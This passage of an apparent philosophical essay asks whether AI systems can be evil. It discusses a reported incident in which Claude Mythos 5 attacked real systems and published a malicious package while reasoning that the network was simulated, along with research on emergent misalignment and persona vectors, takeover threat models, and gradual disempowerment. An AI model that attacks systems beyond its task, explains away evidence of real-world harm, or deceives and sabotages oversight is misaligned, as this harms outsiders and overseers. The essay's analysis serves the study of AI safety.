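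Other models showed the same inconsistency as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it was aware that the researchers might be testing its alignment.

### Self-deception

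Anthropic calls Mythos 5's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence "biased reasoning", while Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning". In a person, this tendency might be self-deception, but philosophers disagree about what self-deception involves. Donald Davidson thought that a self-deceiver believes an unwelcome truth, and that this belief leads him to make himself believe the opposite. A man who knows his business is failing might therefore avoid the accounts and dwell on every good week until he is sure the business is safe.

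Alfred Mele argued in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) that people can deceive themselves without secretly knowing the truth. On his account, they do so when a desire leads them to treat evidence in a biased way and so acquire a false belief, even though their evidence better supports the opposite belief. The businessman can meet these conditions without ever having believed that his business was failing.

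Davidson's account fits Mythos 5 only if the model had some hidden belief that the network was real, and the interpretability results are too weak to show this. Mele's account fits better, because most of the evidence pointed to a real network and the model kept interpreting it as a sign of a simulated one. That account still requires something like a desire, and the bias does seem to have served the task. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, such as inferring that a maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI assistants. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, while random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite.

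When Anthropic paused the record of the package incident shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. This resembles the way people often become more certain that a decision was right once they have begun to act on it.

But a bias can favour a task without coming from a desire. Many of Mythos 5's training exercises took place in simulations, so it may have learned to guess "simulation" when unsure. It may also have been staying consistent with what it had already written. When researchers reminded it to attack only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately 90% of the time, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. This looks more like a tendency to keep going with a task than like wishful thinking.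 Mele's account therefore applies to Mythos 5 only if that learned tendency is enough like a desire.

### Culpable ignorance

Self-deception doesn't normally excuse the harm it leads to. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages it has survived, and he sincerely believes it is safe when he sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

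Clifford's verdict combines two questions, whether the shipowner knew his ship was unsafe and whether he was at fault even if he didn't. The *Model Penal Code* separates them. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless he believes it is false. So a shipowner who had really convinced himself that his ship was safe would not have known it was unsafe, but he might still have been reckless when he suppressed his doubts and negligent when he sent the ship out. Similarly, Mythos 5's recklessness is clearest when it settled on its plan. If, by the time it published the package, it sincerely believed that no real person could be affected, its fault at that moment was closer to negligence, though its earlier handling of the evidence had helped produce that belief.

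In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with a treatment that he would have known was dangerous if he had read his medical journal. He treats the baby in good faith, so any blame seems to begin with his earlier failure to read the journal, which Smith calls a "benighting act". Mythos 5 may have made a similar mistake when it wrote that a real attack would not be okay and then failed to test whether the network was real.

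Gideon Rosen sets a stricter condition, arguing that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. He adds that we can rarely be sure this happened. Nothing in the record clearly shows that Mythos 5 knew it ought to investigate further and chose not to. On Rosen's view, the model might not be to blame, but neither would many careless doctors and shipowners, which is a good reason to think his condition is too strict.

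Mythos 5 could have acted well without finding out whether the network was real. In a passage that cheema quotes, Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, advises a model that suspects a test "to behave as if the consequences may be real". If the model had followed this advice, it could have stopped as soon as it saw that a real attack would be wrong. Its belief that the network was simulated is therefore a weaker excuse than it first seems, especially since an agent that has often mistaken real people for simulated ones has reason to distrust that belief. The model's best excuse is that its training may have left it unable to doubt the belief, in which case some of the fault would lie with its developers.

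## Whether a system, and not only its acts, can be evil

Even if Claude Mythos 5 was reckless when it published its malicious package, that judgement covers only one act, not its character. Calling someone evil condemns the whole person and usually implies a prediction about what he will do next. A single act seldom justifies either the condemnation or the prediction. One of Browning's policemen, for example, may have done evil in Poland and then harmed nobody for the rest of his life.

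### What makes a character evil

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of evil character differ over whether it consists in acts, feelings or motives, and over whether an evil person must show these regularly or only be disposed to. Kekes thinks that people are evil when they are "regular sources of evil". This explains why the label is so harsh, since someone who keeps doing evil deserves it. Russell objects that a killer might spend years planning and fantasising, and then murder many people in one afternoon. Such a killer seems evil, though she has never done evil regularly. Russell and Peter Brian Barry therefore treat evil character as a strong disposition. An evil person is very likely to do evil given the chance, and can be evil before doing any, just as a glass can be fragile before anyone drops it.

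Colin McGinn instead defines an evil character as one that takes pleasure in other people's pain and is pained by their pleasure. Calder objects with two examples. The first is a driver who routinely runs people down because he doesn't care about them, and feels nothing as he does it. The second is a man who cannot help enjoying the sight of pain and is horrified at himself. McGinn's theory implies that the second man is evil and the driver is not, but the driver seems evil and the second man seems to deserve pity.

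Calder holds that someone is evil if they are regularly prone to desire serious harm to others for an unworthy goal. Critics ask why a person who has such desires but never hurts anybody should count as the worst sort of person. A defender can answer that these desires usually lead to harm, or that judgements of character concern a person's psychology rather than its effects. But the second answer leaves it unclear why Calder's account excludes feelings, which are also part of a person's psychology.

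Daniel Haybron's account is the most demanding. He holds that an evil person is not "aligned with the good" to any significant extent, meaning that the person almost never feels concern for others and has no motivation to help them or do right. Haybron likes the symmetry with a moral saint, who is almost perfectly aligned with the good. Russell denies the symmetry because some villains are brave and loyal. Barry replies that real saints had flaws too. Calder's counterexample is Bob, who often tortures children for fun but also volunteers at a care home out of compassion for old people. Haybron's theory implies that Bob is not evil, which is very hard to accept.

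The indifferent optimiser takes no pleasure in pain, so McGinn would not call it evil, and neither would Kekes, who requires malevolence for every evil act. It comes much closer to evil on the other accounts, because it is very likely to kill whenever killing serves its goal, pursues outcomes that cannot happen without people's deaths, and has no concern for anyone. Haybron's description fits it better than it fits any human being, though the verdict still depends on whether it is a responsible agent.

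### Pressure and fixed characters

Most people would do terrible things in some circumstances, as Milgram's volunteers did. If that were enough to make someone evil, most people would be evil. Russell therefore considers only what a person would do in "autonomy-favoring" conditions, where nobody has deceived, threatened, coerced or pressured her and she can do what she truly wants.

Calder doubts that the restriction is needed. Most of Milgram's volunteers were surprised and distressed, and might have refused to come back for another session. If so, they never had a strong disposition to hurt anyone. Any who would have come back willingly were perhaps evil after all. Russell's theory also implies that a regime like Nazi Germany mostly gets ordinary people to do evil things, but one could hold instead that it makes many of them evil.

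Russell's restriction matters for AI because testers often put models in made-up situations, as in the four Claude incidents. On Russell's view, the models' behavior in those incidents is poor evidence of their character, however bad that behavior was.

Some philosophers add that an evil character must be fixed. They see an evil person as almost hopeless, beyond "communication and negotiation, reform and redemption", in Russell's words. Calder compares Darlene, who has a deep-seated disposition to do evil and hardly resists it, with Geoff, who has such a disposition too but is capricious and doesn't care whether he keeps it. It is hard to see why only Darlene should count as evil, because if Geoff is torturing people now, the chance that he will later lose interest does little to excuse him.

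With a machine, "fixed" could mean either hard to change by argument or impossible to edit directly. No argument would persuade the optimiser to give up its goal, and it would resist anyone who tried to change it, but an engineer who got access to it might change the goal in an afternoon. Human characters are fixed in both senses, so philosophers writing about people have not had to choose between them.

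### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The examples contained no threats or hostile opinions. Afterwards the model answered some unrelated questions by saying it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

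The effect varied with the questions and the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that insecure code had none either when the examples presented it as educational. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was giving it to people who had not asked for it.

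Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then gave both versions 240 sentences to finish. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life. Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in one. The effect appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

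Other training data can produce higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% on unrelated prompts for models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data. Low rates are harder to interpret. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that about 5% of coherent answers were classed as misaligned even when models were fine-tuned on harmless preferences, some aesthetic and some scatological. A rate that low may show only that fine-tuning has unsettled the model. This explanation is much less convincing for a rate of 30%, or for Schreiber and Goldstein's results, which subtract the effect of training on secure code.

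*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 sets of training data, suggests that fine-tuning often produces some vices without others. One would expect them to appear together if fine-tuning simply turned the assistant into a villain. Deception rose fairly consistently, but models with similar overall rates of misbehavior could misbehave in very different ways. The study also found no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect in both runs only in open models above 200 billion parameters. The newer study trained each combination of model and data only once, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

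### A direction labelled "evil"

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features, each a direction in the space of possible activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the thousand that had risen most and added each in turn to the model's activity, a technique called steering. Ten of these features strongly controlled the model's misbehaviour.

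Wang and colleagues named the most powerful feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active when a morally questionable character is speaking. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other features involved sarcasm.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar finding by Anthropic's researchers. Chen and colleagues (2025) identified directions, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as sycophancy and "evil". Steering a model along the evil direction makes it behave in evil ways. Training data, a developer's standing instructions or a few examples in the conversation can also push a model in that direction. The direction breaks down into more specific features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

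The label refers to a particular idea of evil. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts such a vector, defines "evil" as seeking to harm people "out of malice and hatred" and taking satisfaction in their pain. This is roughly Kekes's theory combined with half of McGinn's.

The villainous persona seems to come from the model's training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that researchers can find the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to such features and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. Steering with a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%.

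Fine-tuning also makes some of a model's internal features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening several of these features could bring a misaligned model back into line, though weakening many of the same features in a normal model did little to make it misbehave. The misbehaviour therefore seems to involve both gaining a villainous character and losing a restraint, and a theory of evil that mentioned only one of these would describe such models badly.

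The misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not return fully to normal, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that other kinds of misalignment would be this easy to remove. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and these cycles were sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If an evil character has to be hard to change, these models don't have one.

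### Malice or a part in a story

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author, and the assistant that users talk to to one of the author's characters. The model learns to portray many characters by predicting huge amounts of text, and later training selects and refines one. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code may well be malicious, so training on such examples makes the assistant more malicious in general. If the user in the examples asks for insecure code, supplying it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad effect disappears. Marks and colleagues liken this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

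A declared motive may mean little, as an example in the same post shows. When someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Its later training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, so the idea presumably came from stories like Bostrom's.

A model that talks about killing people may not be just playing a part, because that requires a player distinct from the character. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. We don't need to suppose that the Queen has a mind, because Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the Queen explain whatever the Queen does. Keeling and Street think that a chatbot has no such player behind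 it. They argue that the underlying language model has no coherent psychology of its own, and that the best way to predict the conversation is to attribute beliefs and intentions to the character. On a theory of mind that they find plausible, this is enough for the character to have them. If so, a villain's hostility cannot be a pretence, because there is no one behind the character to pretend.

Jonathan Birch, whose view Keeling and Street oppose, thinks a chatbot's lasting character is an illusion. Computers in different cities may process successive turns of one conversation, with only the written record connecting them. On his view, there is no one in a chatbot who could hold the grudge it seems to hold. Marks and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model has aims of its own and uses the assistant character to hide them. In that case, the assistant's hostility might be an act,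 and the model's own aims could be better or worse than the hostility suggests.

Hostile words cannot show whether a model has malice or is only portraying it, since both would produce them. A better test is whether its behaviour depends on somebody getting hurt, as malice would, or on what suits the part, as a performance would. Researchers could vary these separately by giving the model a dull job, such as copying drug doses into a simulated hospital's records, where nothing calls for a villain but a wrong figure would injure a patient. A malicious system would falsify the dose, especially when nobody was checking, even if this made it worse at its job. A system playing a villain would behave worst when someone invited it to make a speech. Ward and colleagues' test could then help to show whether the model was aiming at the injury. If it stopped falsifying the dose on learning that the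 patient would suffer the same injury anyway, the injury was probably its aim.

The evidence so far leans towards the view that these models are portraying a malicious character. They openly declare malice that a sensible malicious person would hide, sometimes in the style of a cartoon villain. Some of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. But when the researchers looked at models trained to cheat on real programming tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight without the broad villainy, which looks less like portrayal. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

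Fine-tuning might instead damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while making it preserve the differences between its characters. If the assistant still became a villain, the damage could not be the whole explanation.

Playing a role is also a limited excuse. The school play is harmless because the other children know it is a play. A man who stayed in character as a bully all day, among colleagues who were not acting, would be bullying them. He might feel no malice, but he would be choosing to hurt them for the sake of his performance. A model that plays a villain while it has access to real computer systems is in a similar position if it can tell the systems are real.

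### The weights, the persona or the conversation

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they are the natural place to locate a disposition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) also defines character by how a model tends to behave, not by its internal states. But the same weights can produce a virtuous or a villainous character, depending on the prompt. A low rate of misaligned answers, such as 6%, is a weak defence against calling a model evil, since nobody would excuse a doctor who poisoned six patients in a hundred. A stronger defence is that most of these experiments measured only what models wrote, and those answers had not harmed anyone.

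If evil belongs to the persona, averaging all of a model's answers may be misleading. A villain who appeared in one conversation in five, and was vicious throughout, would produce the same 20% as a single character who lapsed one time in five. Haybron could call the villain evil but not the character who lapsed. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking several questions in each conversation. Still, a persona in the abstract, like Iago, has not done anything, and it can act only when a model enacts it.

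Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men hold in turn. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a prompt can produce misaligned answers without any change to the weights. Researchers put eight examples of harmful financial or sports advice into the prompt. About a third of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned when the examples were presented as demonstrations of how the assistant answers, compared with about 1% when the same advice appeared as documents.

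On Russell's theory, such a prompt looks more like pressure than character. Fine-tuning is closer to JoJo's upbringing, because it happens before anyone asks the system anything and changes how it will respond. The table applies each theory to a model fine-tuned on insecure code, setting aside whether the model is a responsible agent.

| Author | Most natural bearer | Verdict on the fine-tuned model |
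|---|---|---|
| Kekes | The weights, which last long enough to have a record | Not evil so far, because its record is mostly of hostile words |
| Russell and Barry | The weights, which hold the disposition | Unproven, because nobody knows how often it would do serious harm when free to choose |
| McGinn | Whatever has feelings, if anything does | Unproven, because talk of enjoying pain is weak evidence of enjoyment |
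| Calder | The persona, if it lasts long enough to have regular desires | Depends on whether it wants harm or only portrays someone who does |
| Haybron | The weights or the persona | The weights are not evil, because most answers are acceptable, but a consistently vicious persona might be |

All these theories assume that a character affects behaviour in more than one kind of situation. Emergent misalignment suggests that some models have something like such a character, since training on code changed what they said about killing people. But Lindsey writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In May 2026, Anthropic found that training on cases close to a test of misconduct improved the results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved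 its behaviour more widely, although this material looked nothing like the tests. Marks and colleagues' theory could explain the difference, because a story reveals much more about the assistant's character than practice on one kind of test does.

If a model behaves well only in some contexts, its behaviour elsewhere may be unrelated to the character its developers intended. It could be kind in conversation and ruthless when running a business, in which case no single description of its character would be accurate. It could still be evil, just as Bob's compassion for old people, though real, does not excuse what he does to children.

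## What each account tells us to look for in a dangerous AI

An AI system can be dangerous without having an evil character. People who forecast AI catastrophes worry mostly about systems that would kill without wanting to hurt anyone, and their argument depends largely on two claims that Bostrom defended in 2012.

### Why a catastrophe needs no ill will

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. But the thesis is only about which machines are possible, so it doesn't show that engineers are likely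 to build one with a dangerous goal.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and gets more computers and energy. Even a modest goal can have this effect. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine has no other use for the resources, it has no reason to stop.

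Good behaviour may be a poor guide to what a machine will do later. It may cooperate with people while this serves its goal, then turn against them once it expects to do better without them, even though it cares about them no less than before.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent machine could mine asteroids and still not leave people alone. Living things contain energy, which is worth collecting if that takes less energy than it yields. If the machine enclosed the sun to capture its light, the earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might compete with the first. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented, and he thinks the remaining ones survive because some people like horses.

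Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on Soares's post. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he doubted that the machine would kill them for resources. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, so a machine that cared about us even slightly might let us live. Christiano thought it more likely that AI systems at war with each other would seize whatever they needed to win, or that a fairly weak system would kill people, or threaten to, because it had no safer way to take control. Soares replied that his post was only about a machine that didn't care about people at all, and that he had not tried to show there that a machine would be like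 this.

Christiano's objection is a good reason to doubt that indifference makes extinction almost certain. An AI could fight a war for resources or make threats without malice. But the objection does change how much the machine would be at fault, because a system that carries out threats uses harm as a means, whereas one that freezes the earth to collect sunlight kills people as a side effect.

### Grace's objections, four years later

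In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed gaps in the argument for catastrophic AI risk and described what the world might look like if each gap mattered, so we can compare her objections with what has happened since.

Grace argued that a system can pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. A robot might tidy a house using a huge collection of reflexes and never look for strange new ways to do it. If most AI systems were like this, they would make plans and pursue goals but rarely do anything shocking. Today's agents are more inventive than Grace's robot but much less ambitious than Bostrom's optimiser. The Claude models that broke into outside companies found routes to their goals that the robot would never look for. Yet Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, and nothing they did looked like a plan to control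 the world.

Grace also suggested that AI systems might learn human values closely enough. Image models that learn from photographs hardly ever leave the nose off a face, so a model that learns from human behaviour may not leave out anything vital either. People's values also differ, and a future run by a machine whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than one run by human strangers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, then most people would ruin it for one another, given enough power. Either small differences in values matter less than the argument assumes, or powerful people are dangerous too.

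If Grace was right about this, developers should mostly get the values they train for. Emergent misalignment and the narrow effects of Claude's character training are evidence against her view. Her comparison with faces is more accurate for ordinary conversation, where most models behave decently. However, unlike a badly drawn face, which is harmless, an agent that behaves decently in 99 situations may do great damage in the hundredth.

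She also objects that intelligence alone brings little power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today benefits from what millions of others have discovered. A clever machine might likewise achieve little if people denied it money, rights and access. This objection is weaker now that companies let agents use the internet and run many of them together, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But people still control how much access they give them.

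Grace's point about short-term goals has held up best. Someone who cares only about winning the current chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources. Most current agents have tasks that end within hours or days, which gives us some reason to doubt that they would try to take over the world. But having a short task doesn't stop an agent from harming an outsider whose computer is in the way of completing it.

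Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argued that her objections either already had answers or failed against a slightly different version of the argument. The break-ins support them on one point, that a system can do serious harm without maximising anything. Grace's objections now give us better reason to doubt a sudden takeover by a single machine than to think advanced AI is safe.

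### Accidents without an aim

A system that pursues an ordinary task recklessly, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did, could cause a disaster if it had control of something more important than a software package. A system might also fail without pursuing anything in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this second sort. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

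error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely random scores 1.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, the score rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. In one of their examples, a system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry,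 and the plant melts down.

The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the score is only a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and almost no bias would score close to 1 even though it hardly ever made a mistake. It also says that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In a reply, one of the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, are also old now.

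More recent evidence points the other way in at least one case. The invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues collected all erred in the same direction, which is bias rather than variance. Accidents remain a danger, though, because averaging, the usual way to reduce random error, is hard to apply to agents. When Hägele and colleagues averaged many answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't average many attempts at an action like shutting down a reactor.

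### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies and governments may slowly stop serving human interests without anyone deciding that they should, and without any machine scheming, rebelling or even making a mistake. These institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without them. A state that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that pressure weakens.

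*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have no real say in where civilisation goes. It counts this loss of influence as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to recover it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. It classes the intent behind gradual loss of control as "unintentional".

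Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows things down. In reality, he argues, people notice what is happening and form movements, and the resulting conflict could change or reverse the trend. He is surely right that people will resist, but resistance needs leverage, which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. A strike, for example, would mean little to an employer whose factory runs without workers. Much therefore depends on whether people object while their labour and votes still count.

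*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word. In the feedback data, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, for unclear reasons. A person who lets a chatbot write a message to his wife has given up some control over his own life, but such cases are only weak evidence about what will happen to economies and states.

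### Messy goals and genocide

Carlsmith also distinguishes "clean" agents, which direct everything they do towards one goal, from "messy" ones, such as people, whose goals and habits vary with the situation. History suggests that messy agents can do terrible things, and some would explain genocide this way. The Nazis were organised enough to murder people across a continent, yet the Jews posed no threat and killing them brought the regime no real benefit. The Khmer Rouge wanted Cambodia to live by farming, but they made untrained city dwellers grow the rice, and mass starvation followed. A machine might similarly be clean enough to gain great power but too messy to use it for anything sensible.

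The analogy confuses irrational beliefs with inconsistent goals. The Nazis' beliefs about Jews were false, but they acted on them steadily for years, even using trains they needed for the war. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, this looks like bias. Cambodia is a better example of inconsistency, because the regime's methods defeated its own plan to feed the country, though it also murdered its supposed enemies deliberately.

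Both genocides also depended on hostility towards a group and on thousands of people willing to take part. A machine might learn such hostility from human writing, and copies of itself might replace the willing participants, but messy goals alone would supply neither. Nearly everybody has messy goals and never commits genocide. The analogy supports only the more modest point that an agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to kill millions of people. This is one more reason not to be too reassured by Grace's tidying robot.

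### Spite, learned or instilled

Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), argued that sadistic or psychopathic people in power are a neglected danger to the long-term future, and that advanced technology could make them even more dangerous. A cruel dictator could order an obedient AI to torture his enemies, and the malice would be his. He could also have engineers build a system that wanted people to suffer, and it might go on hurting them after he died.

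Training might also produce spite, a willingness to give something up to make others worse off, without anyone wanting it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, has looked at how this could happen. If training rewards a system for finishing ahead of its rivals, hurting a rival helps as much as improving its own performance. The system might then learn to value other agents' losses for their own sake. This would matter most if the system kept this preference outside the contests that produced it, and nobody knows how likely that is.

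Researchers could test for spite by offering a system a choice between a high score and a slightly lower one that also ruins someone else's score, and seeing whether it ever takes the second. An indifferent system would never give up points to hurt someone unless it got something in return.

### Which dangers count as evil, and what to monitor

Philosophers devised their theories of evil to judge acts rather than predict them, but people who held different theories would look for different signs of evil in an AI. The table is based on the assumption that a machine can be a responsible agent.

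| Account | Routes to disaster that it counts as evil | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Evil requires malice (Kekes) | Spite and cruelty | A system gives something up to hurt people, or its owners want people hurt |
| A missing restraint is enough (Garrard, Morton, Calder) | The indifferent optimiser, most cases of spite and, for Garrard, recklessness | A system considers lethal plans as readily as harmless ones, and harm to people doesn't change its choice |
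| Evil can come from thoughtlessness (Arendt) | Any route on which people, or machines that can think, stop judging what they are doing | People accept a machine's advice without question, and nobody checks the whole result |
| Evil is foreseeable, intolerable and inexcusable harm (Card) | Any of them, if a wrong without an excuse leads to intolerable harm | The possible harm is very large, managers ignore warnings, and people are losing the means to stop it |

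Incoherent failure is the hardest kind to call evil. A system that causes a reactor meltdown because it lost track of its task has no malice, and it didn't consider the victims' lives and disregard them. But the people who put it in charge may have been reckless, and if they knew how erratic it was, Card would not excuse them.

Gradual loss of influence is a hard case for a different reason. Each manager who replaces a worker with a machine may have a decent reason and do little harm. Card can look at the practice as a whole, but it must still cause intolerable harm to count as evil. People who could not afford food would plainly suffer such harm, but people with comfortable lives and no political influence might not, since they might find their lives well worth living. Arendt would probably be more troubled by the comfortable version, because people who no longer take part in decisions have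 little occasion to judge them.

The accounts also suggest looking in different places. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites seven proposed indicators, including deception, manipulation, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. None of the seven is hostility, so the list would suit someone who worries about a missing restraint. But every item concerns the behaviour of an AI system. Detecting gradual disempowerment would require studying people instead, for example by measuring how much of a country's income goes to workers, or how often officials overrule a machine's recommendation. Someone following Arendt would also check teams of AI agents, which can look for problems less carefully than a single agent does.

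### A worked example

A test that looks for the wrong warning sign can miss most dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator examines 10,000 AI systems, of which 500 are dangerous. Of those, 50 are malicious and 450 are indifferent to people. The regulator uses a test for hostility that catches 90% of the malicious systems but only 10% of the indifferent ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It would catch 90 dangerous systems, miss 410, and flag 95 safe ones.

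| Kind of system | Number | Flagged | Clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Indifferent | 450 | 45 | 405 |
| Safe | 9,500 | 95 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 185 | 9,815 |

The test catches 90 of the 500 dangerous systems, or 18%. Of the 9,815 systems with a clean result, 410 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the regulator's estimate of the risk only from 5% to about 4.2%.

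Yet the test works well for its intended purpose. A clean result cuts the chance that a system is malicious from 0.5% to about 0.05%. If a different test caught 80% of dangerous systems of both kinds, with the same false alarm rate, a clean result would reduce the overall risk to about 1.1%.

The result depends heavily on how common malice is among dangerous systems. If half of them were malicious, the hostility test would catch that half, and a clean result would lower the risk to about 2.6%.

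Some tools that researchers already use, including persona vectors for "evil", could have this blind spot. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts such a vector partly from a pair of prompts in which a character called Alex either wants only to make others suffer and speaks with "quiet malice", or devotes himself to human wellbeing. Neither version of Alex is indifferent to people. A monitor based on this contrast might still detect indifference, since an indifferent character also lacks the good Alex's concern for people, but someone would need to test that before relying on it.

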